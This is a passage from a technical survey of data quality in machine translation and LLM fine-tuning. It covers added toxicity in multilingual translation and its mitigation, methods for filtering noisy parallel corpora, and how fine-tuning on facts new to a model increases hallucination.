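In the five directions into English, the total fell from 13 to 11. Over all ten directions it fell by only about 5%, and for Venetian it rose. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the toxicity filter, because the other filters changed the data at the same time and probably account for most of the gains in quality. The test sentences also came from FLORES-200, a benchmark of formal text that rarely leads to toxic translations.

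### Sentences that provoke added toxicity

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) ran a more demanding test in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. They used a version of NLLB-200 with 3.3 billion parameters to translate the 472,991 English sentences in the HolisticBias dataset into 164 languages. Most of the English sentences combine a template, a noun and one of nearly 600 descriptions of people, as in "I am a disabled parent." None contains a word from the toxicity list.

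Depending on the language, between 0% and 5% of the translations contained a listed word. The average was 0.36%, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. The range stops at 5% partly because the researchers left out languages above that level, judging their word lists to be faulty. The rate was highest for nonsense words (3.0%), followed by terms for sexual orientation (1.5%) and for gender and sex (0.7%). One of the nonsense words was "doff", which resembles "dof", South African slang for "stupid".

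A language's rate of added toxicity was almost uncorrelated with its translation quality (−0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.12), which the researchers measured on FLORES-200 because HolisticBias has no reference translations. A good score on a standard benchmark is therefore no evidence that a system rarely adds insults.

Native speakers checked every flagged translation in eight of the languages. All 1,827 flagged Spanish translations were toxic, but 36% of the flags in Western Persian and 59% of those in Simplified Chinese were false alarms. For FLORES-200, the detector flagged only 37 items across the eight languages, and five were toxic. The small counts in the filtering experiment may therefore be mostly false alarms.

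### Hallucinated and mistranslated toxicity

A translation system can add a toxic word that corresponds to nothing in the source, which is called hallucinated toxicity, or translate a harmless source word as a toxic one, which is called mistranslated toxicity. Researchers tell the two apart by estimating how much the system relied on the source when it produced the toxic word.

A method called ALTI+ divides the responsibility for each predicted word among the source tokens and the words already written. In each layer of the network, it measures how much each token contributes to the layer's output, and it then combines the layers to trace the prediction back to the original tokens. If $r_{t,s}$ is the share of source token $s$ in the prediction at step $t$, the source contribution is

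$$c_t = \sum_s r_{t,s}.$$

The rest, $1-c_t$, comes from the words already written. The No Language Left Behind team gives four examples of translation into English.

| Source language and meaning | Word in the translation | Source contribution | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof, on biological clocks that run without outside cues | "idiots" | 0.35 | Hallucinated |
| Quechua, on treating symptoms | "ass", in "a pain in the ass" | 0.20 | Hallucinated |
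| Northern Kurdish, on a dinosaur's large claw | "penis" | 0.68 | Mistranslated |
| German, on not joking about the Nazis | "Nazis" | 0.77 | Correct |

In the Quechua example, the system had already written "pain in the", and those words contributed most to the next one.

For HolisticBias, Costa-jussà and colleagues treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of hallucination. They looked at the translated words that corresponded to the description of the person, such as "gangly". The source contribution was above 40% for 45.6% of the toxic words and 54.8% of the non-toxic ones. The toxic words therefore depended somewhat less on the source, but nearly half of them look more like mistranslations than hallucinations.

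Mismatched pairs may not be responsible for all of these toxic words. A system can confuse a rare word with a similar one, or choose a translation with roughly the right meaning but a much more offensive tone, as one did when it translated "queer" with a Spanish slur. Source contribution can't identify the cause in the training data. In *ReSeTOX*, García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023) point out that a system can also learn a toxic mistranslation from a mismatched pair.

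The 40% threshold is also rough. About 45% of the non-toxic words fell below it, and the average source contribution was almost the same for toxic words (40.1%) as for non-toxic ones (40.7%). *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that the pattern of source contributions indicates hallucination better than their total share. The signs of hallucination were contributions concentrated on a few source words and contributions that hardly changed from one output word to the next.

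Toxicity was also more common where translations were unstable. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured how much the translation of a description varied when only the noun changed, using the Gini impurity, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of nouns for which the system used translation $i$. It is 0 if the translation never changes and about 0.97 if it differs for each of the 30 nouns. Where the impurity was above 0.9 and the source contribution was below 40%, 0.60% of the translations had a toxic word for the description, twice the overall rate.

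### Retraining without the unbalanced pairs

Retraining on filtered data is a better test of whether the pairs cause the added toxicity. In an appendix, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small systems to translate from English into eight languages, using four versions of the data for each. One version had no toxicity filter. The second excluded pairs whose two sides differed by at least two listed items, the third excluded pairs with any such difference, and the fourth excluded all pairs containing a listed item. The table shows the amount of toxicity detected with the word lists in each system's translations.

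| Target language | No filter | Differences of two or more removed | Any difference removed | All toxicity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
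| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |

Removing pairs with any difference cut the count by 81% or more in every language. The weaker filter, the kind the No Language Left Behind team recommended, cut the total by only 18% and raised the count in three languages. It probably missed most of the harmful pairs, because a single added insult creates a difference of only one.

Removing pairs with any difference changed translation quality by at most half a point on chrF, a version of the character-overlap score, in every language except French. The unfiltered French system scored 46.4, while the three filtered ones scored about 63. Something other than toxic pairs may have gone wrong in the unfiltered system's training, so its count of 7,168 is a doubtful baseline. The reduction over the other seven languages is still 91%.

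This is strong evidence that unbalanced pairs caused most of the toxicity that the lists detected in these systems, but not that all those pairs were mismatched. If the English list lacks an insult that the Spanish list contains, a correct translation of that insult looks unbalanced, and the filter removes it. A system trained on the remaining data might never learn the Spanish word, which would lower its toxicity count but also leave it unable to translate the insult when a speaker uses it. The experiment measured only detected toxicity and general quality, so it could not reveal this side effect.

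### Blocking toxic words during decoding

Filtering has the practical drawback that developers must train the whole system again. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, introduced a method called MinTox that leaves the trained system unchanged:

1. Translate the sentence as usual and check the translation against the word list.
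2. If it contains a listed word, check the source sentence too.
3. If the source contains no listed word, ban the toxic word and run beam search again.

The system originally translated the English sentence "Just so you know, I'm a stocky girl" into Spanish with a word meaning "stupid". When that word was banned, the system produced the correct "robusta".

ReSeTOX, the earlier method by García Gilabert and colleagues, also works during decoding. When it detects toxicity in a partial translation, it makes one small adjustment to the network's attention values, which control how the system uses the words it has already written. The adjustment makes toxic words less likely while keeping the other predictions close to the originals. ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages. García Gilabert and colleagues also tried deleting the toxic words, but this left broken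 sentences such as the Spanish for "Hello, I'm a grandfather without".

The MinTox paper compares both methods on a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. It estimates quality on HolisticBias with an automatic score that needs no reference translation.

| Method | Flagged, FLORES-200 | BLEU, FLORES-200 | Flagged, HolisticBias | Estimated quality, HolisticBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.592% | 17.96 | 0.407% | 3.99 |
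| ReSeTOX | 0.585% | 16.59 | 0.232% | 3.33 |
| MinTox | 0.033% | 17.29 | 0.030% | 3.73 |

MinTox removed more than 90% of the flagged words on both datasets, with some loss of quality. On FLORES-200, most of the flagged words that native speakers checked were harmless, so the reduction there is less impressive than it looks. By banning harmless words, MinTox may have replaced correct translations, which could explain part of the drop in BLEU.

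A native speaker also checked MinTox's output for spoken English sentences from HolisticBias. In Spanish, the number of toxic translations fell from 826 to 76, 17 of which the word list had missed. In Catalan, it fell from 231 to 21. Most of the remaining Catalan cases contained "porqueria" (filth), because MinTox bans only one way of splitting a word into tokens and the system can produce the same word from different tokens. MinTox also does nothing if the source contains a toxic word, even when the translation adds another. It is less effective when the output is speech, where it reduced detected toxicity by 24% to 54%, because it can ban words only in the text the system writes before generating the audio.

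Blocking a word doesn't correct what the system learned from its training data. If MinTox banned "idiots" in the Wolof example, the translation might still be about self-absorbed people instead of biological clocks. ReSeTOX changed a vulgar Spanish translation of "dreadlocked grandfathers" to one that means "daring grandfathers", which is polite but still wrong. García Gilabert and colleagues found that ReSeTOX worked better when the source contribution was low, especially in languages with little training data. For toxic mistranslations learned from mismatched pairs, they consider filtering and retraining more effective.

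### Newer systems and tests

*Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) extended the HolisticBias approach to about six million sentences in eight languages. Translators worked on the templates, nouns and descriptions separately, and a program combined them with the correct grammatical forms. Up to 2.3% of translations of these sentences contained added toxicity.

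*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates across 207 languages, but used less provocative text. It replaced the word lists with OmniTOX, a classifier that scores whole sentences for toxicity and can therefore recognise insults that no list contains. The evaluation flagged a translation if it scored much higher than its source, after a correction for differences between languages. The table includes NLLB-200, Gemma 3 (a general language model from Google) and two new Meta systems.

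| System | Flagged, into English | Flagged, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3 billion parameters) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |

Alastruey and colleagues conclude that none of the systems adds meaningful toxicity, but warn that their test sentences may be unlikely to provoke it. Many of the flags could also be false alarms, because the researchers set the main threshold so that about 5% of harmless reference pairs would exceed it. The classifier has had little testing outside the most common languages. It supports more than 1,600 languages, but the researchers could measure its accuracy in only 30. In those, its ability to rank toxic sentences above harmless ones ranged from nearly perfect to not much better than chance.

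## How noisy parallel corpora are filtered

A toxicity filter removes only one kind of bad pair. Translation developers also need to remove copies, unrelated sentences and text in the wrong language, which together can make up most of a web crawl. They usually apply rules that need little compute first, then score the remaining pairs with neural networks. On one German–English crawl, a good filter more than doubled the BLEU score of the resulting system. But its most important component, used without a simple language check, did worse than selecting pairs at random.

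### The WMT filtering tasks

Much of the evidence about filters comes from competitions at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering* (Koehn, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2018) describes the first. Each team scored the quality of every pair in the same raw German–English crawl, which contained a billion English words. From each team's scores, the organisers made two selections of the highest-scoring pairs, one with 10 million English words and one with 100 million. They trained identical translation systems on each selection and averaged the BLEU scores over six test sets, including news, talks, medical documents and software texts. They announced only the news test set in advance, to discourage filters that simply picked out news.

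Two later tasks used languages with far smaller amounts of clean data (Koehn, Guzmán and colleagues, 2019, *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering*; Koehn, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2020, *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering*). In the 2023 task, teams could also build the pairs themselves from separate collections of web text (Sloto, Thompson and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Parallel Data Curation*).

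| Year | Languages | Raw data | Amount kept | Teams | Best approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | German–English | 1 billion English words | 10 or 100 million words | 17 | Translation-model scores with language identification |
| 2019 | Nepali–English, Sinhala–English | About 60 million words each | 1 or 5 million words | 11 | Sentence embeddings, alone or combined with other scores |
| 2020 | Pashto–English, Khmer–English | 12 and 58 million words | 5 million words | 10 | Pairing the sentences again before filtering |
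| 2023 | Estonian–Lithuanian | 53 and 63 million sentences | Teams' choice | 2 | The organisers' own embedding system |

In 2018, the best neural system trained on 100 million filtered words scored 32.1 BLEU. Filters from three other teams produced systems that scored within half a point of that, while the weakest filter produced one that scored 6.2. Neural systems usually did best when trained on about 100 million words, a tenth of the crawl.

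Keeping too much data did more harm in 2019. The best score for Nepali was 6.9 with 1 million words, but the same filter scored 2.5 with 5 million. For Sinhala, the best score fell from 6.4 to 4.0 with the larger selection. Phrase-based systems trained on the same selections improved with the extra data, consistent with their resistance to noise in earlier experiments.

### Rules and language identification

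The first stage needs no neural network. Koehn and colleagues list typical rules, which remove a pair if:

- either sentence is too short, too long or mostly made up of symbols
- the two sentences differ greatly in length
- names, numbers, email addresses or web addresses on the two sides don't match
- the two sentences are so similar that one is probably a copy.

In 2019, filtering rules and language identification together removed over 80% of the data for some teams. Such rules can also remove good pairs. For example, one pair that the 2018 organisers considered acceptable gives a date as 24.03.2010 in German and 2010-03-24 in English, so a strict comparison of the numbers could reject it.

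Language identification software can filter out pairs that are in the wrong languages. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*, kept only pairs that a standard tool identified as German on one side and English on the other. This removed nearly 70% of the crawl, including many fragments of numbers and punctuation to which the tool had assigned a language more or less at random. A system trained on a random sample of the remaining pairs scored 26.6 BLEU on the 2016 news test set, compared with 16.2 for one trained on a random sample of the whole crawl. Its output also no longer contained the copied sentences he had seen from the system trained on unfiltered data.

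Filtering tools are less dependable for languages with little data. In 2020, teams reported mixed results from language identification, and some chose not to use it for Pashto.

### Scoring pairs with translation models

Rules can't tell whether two fluent sentences mean the same thing. A translation model can help, because it gives a probability to any target, including one it would never produce itself. Junczys-Dowmunt trained two models on a million clean pairs, model $A$ from German to English and model $B$ from English to German. For a German sentence $x$ and an English sentence $y$, the average loss per word under model $A$ is

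$$H_A(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_A(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of $y$. The loss $H_B(x \mid y)$ is the same quantity in the other direction. His method, dual conditional cross-entropy, combines the two:

$$D(x,y) = \big|H_A(y \mid x) - H_B(x \mid y)\big| + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H_A(y \mid x) + H_B(x \mid y)\big).$$

The score is $e^{-D}$, which is close to 1 for the best pairs and close to 0 for the worst. The first part of the formula penalises pairs to which the two models assign different probabilities, and the second part penalises pairs to which both assign low probability. The losses in this table are invented.

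| Pair | $H_A$ | $H_B$ | Difference | Average | $D$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.165 |
| Unrelated sentences | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.001 |
| Long German sentence with the target "Read more" | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.002 |
| German sentence copied to the English side | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.577 |

"Read more" is so common on websites that model $A$ gives it a fairly high probability after almost any sentence, but model $B$ can't recover a long German sentence from it. The difference between the losses reveals this mismatch. The unrelated sentences have nearly equal losses, so only the average reveals that they don't match. Leaving out the difference lowered the BLEU score from 35.1 to 33.8, and leaving out the average lowered it to 31.7.

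Many of the selected pairs were still of little use, such as correctly translated lists of dates. Junczys-Dowmunt therefore added a score for how much the English side resembled news. The score uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. It is the sentence's perplexity under a model of the raw crawl divided by its perplexity under a model of news, capped at 1. The filter drops pairs that score below 0.25. For example, a list of dates with a perplexity of 50 under the crawl model and 500 under the news model would score 0.1 and be dropped.

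The full filter multiplies the three scores for language, translation and resemblance to news. Each selection in the next table contains 100 million English words from the crawl.

| Training data | BLEU, 2016 news test |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the crawl | 16.2 |
| Random sample after language identification | 26.6 |
| Dual cross-entropy without language identification | 15.4 |
| Dual cross-entropy with language identification | 35.1 |
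| Full filter, including resemblance to news | 36.0 |
| Clean WMT data, no crawl | 33.9 |

The system trained on the filtered crawl was better than the one trained on the clean data. The news score may have given the filtered data an advantage on a news test, but the filter beat the clean data even without that score. The method still needs clean data to train the scoring models.

### How a filter can concentrate errors

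Without language identification, dual cross-entropy did slightly worse than random selection. Junczys-Dowmunt attributes this to identical strings, which the scoring models rate as perfect translations because copies are easy to predict.

If a filter ranks untranslated pairs highly, strict selection increases their share of the training data. In Khayrallah and Koehn's sample of the raw ParaCrawl corpus, 4% of the pairs were untranslated copies. If a filter ranks all of these copies first and keeps the top-ranked 10% of the corpus, copies make up 40% of what it keeps. In Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments, even a 5% addition of copied targets badly damaged a neural system.

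The same thing happened with Sinhala. In *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, Chaudhary, Tang and colleagues (2019) selected data with dual cross-entropy alone. The 5 million words ranked highest gave a BLEU score of 4.63, but the top 1 million gave 0.33. When they also used language identification, the top 1 million words gave 6.42.

As a filter gets stricter, the pairs it wrongly scores highly make up a larger share of the data it keeps. Adding a second filter helps if it catches errors the first one misses. Language identification is a crude test of translation quality, but it catches the copies that dual cross-entropy rates too highly. Language identification can also remove too much. With a quota of 5 million words, it lowered the Sinhala score from 4.63 to 3.68, possibly because worse pairs then had to fill the quota.

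### Similarity of sentence embeddings

A multilingual embedding model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings in different languages. Filters usually compare the embeddings of the two sentences in a pair by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. This method can work without a translation model for the particular language pair, which is useful when there is little clean data.

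Cosine similarity has a bias of its own. Some sentences have high similarity to many others, so a value of 0.8 can mean a close match for one sentence and very little for another. The system that Chaudhary and colleagues built with LASER, a multilingual embedding toolkit, corrects for this by comparing each pair with its nearest alternatives:

$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{2k\cos(x,y)}{\sum_{y' \in N_k(x)} \cos(x,y') + \sum_{x' \in N_k(y)} \cos(x',y)}.$$

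Here $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ sentences in the other language that are closest to $x$, and $N_k(y)$ is the same for $y$. The formula divides the pair's similarity by the average similarity to these neighbours. If a greeting and its candidate translation have a similarity of 0.80, but their average similarity to their neighbours is 0.78, the margin is only 1.03. A pair of more specific sentences with a similarity of 0.75 and a neighbour average of 0.60 has a margin of 1.25, so it ranks above the greeting pair.

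This table gives BLEU scores from their tests with 1 million words. Bicleaner is a widely used tool that trains a classifier on several simpler measures. The LASER system already included language identification and a rule against copies.

| Filter | Nepali–English | Sinhala–English |
|---|---|---|
| Dual cross-entropy | 2.83 | 0.33 |
| Dual cross-entropy with language identification | 2.19 | 6.42 |
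| Bicleaner with language identification | 5.88 | 6.36 |
| LASER | 7.37 | 7.49 |

Dual cross-entropy, the previous year's best method, failed on Nepali with or without language identification. Most of the clean Nepali data came from the Bible and software menus, which probably made the translation models bad at scoring ordinary web text. A public version of LASER that had not been trained on Nepali still scored 6.06.

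Other filters can work better than embeddings. On the German–English crawl, Junczys-Dowmunt got 34.5 BLEU from embedding similarity with language identification and 35.1 from dual cross-entropy. Adding the similarity score to his best filter lowered BLEU from 36.0 to 35.5. He used cosine similarity without a margin.

In the 2023 task, a simple baseline that matched each sentence to the one with the highest cosine similarity averaged 20.6 BLEU over the four main test sets. The two teams' systems averaged 21.0 and 21.2, although one combined several language identification tools, embeddings, translation scores and a neural classifier. The organisers' margin-based system averaged 23.0. Sloto and colleagues note that both teams built on the plain cosine scores, and that the teams' filters might improve the margin system too. The baseline could put one sentence in several pairs, but the margin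 system used each sentence only once. Some of its advantage may come from avoiding repeated sentences, which can make models loop or recite.

Filters also differ in the length of the sentences they select, which their designers may not intend. In the 5-million-word Nepali selections of 2019, the LASER-based system's sentences averaged 43 English words, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory's averaged 21. The laboratory's system scored higher at this size, 3.4 against 2.8. In 2020, Koehn and colleagues found that methods selecting shorter sentences generally did better. The filters differed in many other ways, so neither comparison shows that length was the cause.

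### Classifiers and quality estimation

A classifier learns from examples to separate good pairs from bad ones. Good examples are easy to get from clean corpora, and developers usually make bad ones by damaging good pairs. In 2020, teams did this by mismatching sentences, cutting off their ends and changing the word order.

Random mismatches are easy to spot, so a classifier trained on them may not learn to detect subtler errors. Huawei's team therefore paired sentences with the neighbours of their correct translations, or with other sentences worded much like those translations. They trained on only 2,000 or 10,000 good pairs, with ten bad examples for each, and their filter was one of the two best that used the organisers' sentence pairs. The other came from Alibaba, whose team combined scores from language models, translation models and word-translation tables. They tried using a classifier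 to weight these scores, but it didn't help.

Most of these methods test whether one sentence is a translation of the other. Quality estimation scores how good the translation is, without using a reference translation. In *There's no Data Like Better Data*, Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) used it to filter WMT training data that was already fairly clean. One of their two quality-estimation models was trained on human ratings of machine translations. For each filtering method, they kept the half of the data that it ranked highest and trained a new translation system on it. The table gives the English–German results on the 2023 test set, measured with COMET, an automatic score based on a neural network.

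| Training data | COMET |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 81.8 |
| Random half | 80.8 |
| Best half, Bicleaner AI | 82.2 |
| Best half, COMETKiwi | 82.9 |
| Best half, BLEURT-QE | 83.5 |

Bicleaner AI is a neural version of Bicleaner, and the methods in the last two rows use quality estimation. Removing a random half of the data lowered the score by one point, while keeping the half that BLEURT-QE rated highest raised it by 1.7. The comparison puts Bicleaner at a slight disadvantage, because ParaCrawl's developers had already used an earlier version on much of this data. The largest gain on the 2023 tests was 2.8 points, for translation between Chinese and English. But on a set of technical talks, filtering did not help in several translation directions.

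BLEURT-QE is not very accurate on single sentences. Its correlation with expert ratings for English–German was 0.38. The gains suggest that even a weak signal is useful when applied to millions of pairs. Peter and colleagues found that quality estimation caught subtle errors, such as a wrong name in an otherwise good translation, but missed some cruder noise, so they recommend running an ordinary noise filter first.

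### Doubts about filter accuracy

Filters are worst at detecting pairs that are partly right, which are common in real corpora. Meng and colleagues tested this by pairing German sentences with wrong English targets that had similar meanings. For each German sentence, they searched a large pool for the wrong target that LASER or COMET scored highest. They then mixed 2,000 of these pairs with 2,000 correct ones and tried to separate the two with four filters.

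LASER identified 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong targets were random. When the wrong targets were similar, all four filters (LASER, COMET, Bicleaner and one based on another multilingual model) did about as well as guessing. The test was especially hard for LASER and COMET, because their scores were used to choose the wrong targets, but the other two filters did no better.

This may be why so many mismatched pairs survive in published corpora. ParaCrawl's developers filter the corpus with Bicleaner, but an audit by Kreutzer and colleagues found many mismatches in a released version.

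Accuracy also varies between languages. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four embedding models on 6,654 translation directions. Each model ranked candidate translations of each source sentence by similarity, and its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct translation. The model with the highest average, 0.963, scored best in fewer than half of the directions, while the model with the lowest, 0.828, scored best in 1,540.

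In one study, nine quality-estimation systems rated professional translations in 41,412 language directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest average for any system was 0.62, and Bicleaner AI averaged 0.21. A filter with one fixed threshold for all languages could therefore discard many professional translations. Scores were generally higher when a system officially supported the target language. Averaging all the systems' ratings did not solve the problem, because the weaker systems diluted the ratings of the stronger ones.

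Ibrahim and colleagues recommend choosing a scoring model and a threshold separately for each translation direction. Their quality-estimation test is not enough to justify that choice, because it included no bad translations and a system that gave every sentence a 1 would come first. They also did not train translation models on filtered data, so the benefit of their recommendation is still unknown.

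### Alternatives to deleting pairs

Deleting a bad web pair can discard a usable sentence, because its correct translation may be elsewhere on the same page. The 2020 organisers released the original documents as well as the sentence pairs, and three teams matched the sentences again before filtering. With 5 million words and no pretraining, the best of these systems, from ByteDance, scored 11.4 BLEU for Pashto and 12.7 for Khmer, compared with 9.7 and 11.0 for the best filters that used the organisers' pairs.

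Developers can also deal with bad targets during training. One example is Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation, which trains on everything before it starts to ignore high-loss targets. Meng and colleagues tested a version that ignores single words instead of whole targets and starts after 1,500 training steps. They also tested error norm truncation, which replaces the loss with the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the target:

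$$\text{error norm} = \big\lVert p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathrm{onehot}(y_t) \big\rVert_2.$$

The term $\mathrm{onehot}(y_t)$ gives the word in the data a probability of 1 and every other word 0. If the model gives the word in the data a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0 however the other 95% is distributed. If that 95% is spread evenly over 95 words, the error norm is about 0.96, and the model is merely unsure. If a single other word has 90%, the error norm is about 1.31, which is stronger evidence of a mistake in the data.

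Meng and colleagues argue that 1,500 steps is too early to trust the model, and that ignoring a word wastes information. Their alternative, self-correction, gradually changes the target. At each position, the model learns from a mixture of the word in the data and its own prediction:

$$\bar q = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y_t) + \lambda\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \lambda = \big(1 - H(p_\theta)\big) \times \mathrm{Time}(t).$$

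The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the model's prediction is more certain, meaning that its entropy $H$ is low. The factor $\mathrm{Time}(t)$ also increases the weight during training. The method also makes the model's predictions sharper over time.

In the real web pair where the English sentence is about alcohol poisoning and the Dutch one is about hunting, ordinary training puts all the weight on the Dutch word for hunting. Suppose that late in training the model gives the correct word a probability of 70% and "hunting" 1%, and that $\lambda$, the weight on the model's own prediction, is 0.6. The new target gives the correct word $0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.42$ and "hunting" $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.01 \approx 0.41$, so the correct word now has slightly more weight.

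The table compares the BLEU scores of these methods. The first column of results is for training data in which half of the targets are wrong ones chosen with LASER. The other columns are for real web data.

| Method | English–Sinhala, half mismatched | English–French, web | English–Swahili, web | Average of seven web corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 18.0 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 17.1 |
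| LASER filter | 17.0 | 41.8 | 12.7 | 17.2 |
| COMET filter | 17.6 | 41.6 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| Loss truncation | 17.9 | 41.2 | 12.5 | 17.0 |
| Error norm truncation | 18.2 | 41.3 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Self-correction | 20.2 | 42.3 | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| Remove exactly the wrong pairs | 20.8 | – | – | – |

The filters helped with French, which had 5 million pairs, but hurt with Swahili, which had only 130,000. They removed 20% of each web corpus. Kreutzer and colleagues' audit had found mismatches in only 11% of the Swahili pairs, so the filters probably removed many good ones.

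Self-correction did best on all seven web corpora. In one test with 30% raw crawl data, it beat training on only the clean pairs, scoring 21.9 BLEU against 21.0. This is possible because a partly wrong pair still contains useful text. Most of the improvement came on sentences whose training targets had been wrong.

Self-correction depends on the model's predictions being better than the data. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn errors early in training and then reinforce them. Copies are the obvious risk, because a model that has learned to copy predicts the next copied word with near certainty. Its prediction would match the bad target, so self-correction would change almost nothing. Loss truncation has the same weakness with errors that follow a rule. The experiments did not test copies separately.

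### Filtering for pretrained models

Pretraining could make filtering less important, since a pretrained model has already learned something about the languages. In 2020, Koehn and colleagues trained two systems on each selection, one from scratch and one starting from mBART, a model pretrained on text in both languages. They also provided a baseline filter that used LASER scores. The table gives BLEU scores for selections of 5 million words.

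| Language and training | LASER baseline | Best filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pashto, from scratch | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Pashto, pretrained | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| Khmer, from scratch | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| Khmer, pretrained | 12.9 | 14.0 |

A better filter improved Pashto translation about as much with pretraining as without it, but for Khmer the gain with pretraining was less than half the gain without it. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.3 BLEU, so chance is unlikely to explain the smaller gain for Khmer.

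The evidence for large language models is more limited, but it suggests that filtering matters less for them. Filtering barely changed translation quality in most of Qorib and colleagues' tests. Llama-2 also translated almost as well when many of its fine-tuning targets were unrelated sentences, so even a perfect filter could improve it only slightly.

Filtering could still be worthwhile for removing systematic errors, such as the word-for-word translations that Llama-2 learned to imitate. But an embedding filter might miss those translations because they keep most of the source's meaning.

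## Fine-tuning on answers the model has no basis for

Filters for translation data compare the two sides of a pair, but that comparison can't reveal the fault in the earlier question about the violinist Tomas Erwell. Even a true target answer can do harm if the model hasn't already learned the date. Several researchers had conjectured that fine-tuning on facts new to a model teaches it to make up others. Later experiments confirmed that this kind of fine-tuning causes errors, but the reason is less clear.

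### Sorting facts by what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. They used short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each with four example questions and answers. They took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones for every prompt, which gave 170 answers per question.

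| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer correct with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some sampled answers correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% |

The unknown category seems reliable, because the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

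Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They trained either for 50 passes over the data, by which time the model had learned every example, or until accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes. The test questions covered facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on its pretraining.

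### How new facts damage old ones

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as it learned more unknown facts. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

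Here $|D|$ is the size of the fine-tuning set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell by that much, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference when training stopped at the model's peak performance, because the model had hardly begun to learn them. After 50 passes through the data, the models trained without them were clearly better. Training on unknown examples also made models worse at seven kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where an obscure town is could make a model worse at naming the founder of a company.

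Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the whole test set and on the highly known facts in it.

| Fine-tuning data | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, stopped early | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
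| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, meaning those it had answered correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked best on facts the model sometimes got right, rather than on those it knew best. Training on these facts seems to teach a model to retrieve facts it knows less well.

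### Guesses that follow the unfamiliar targets

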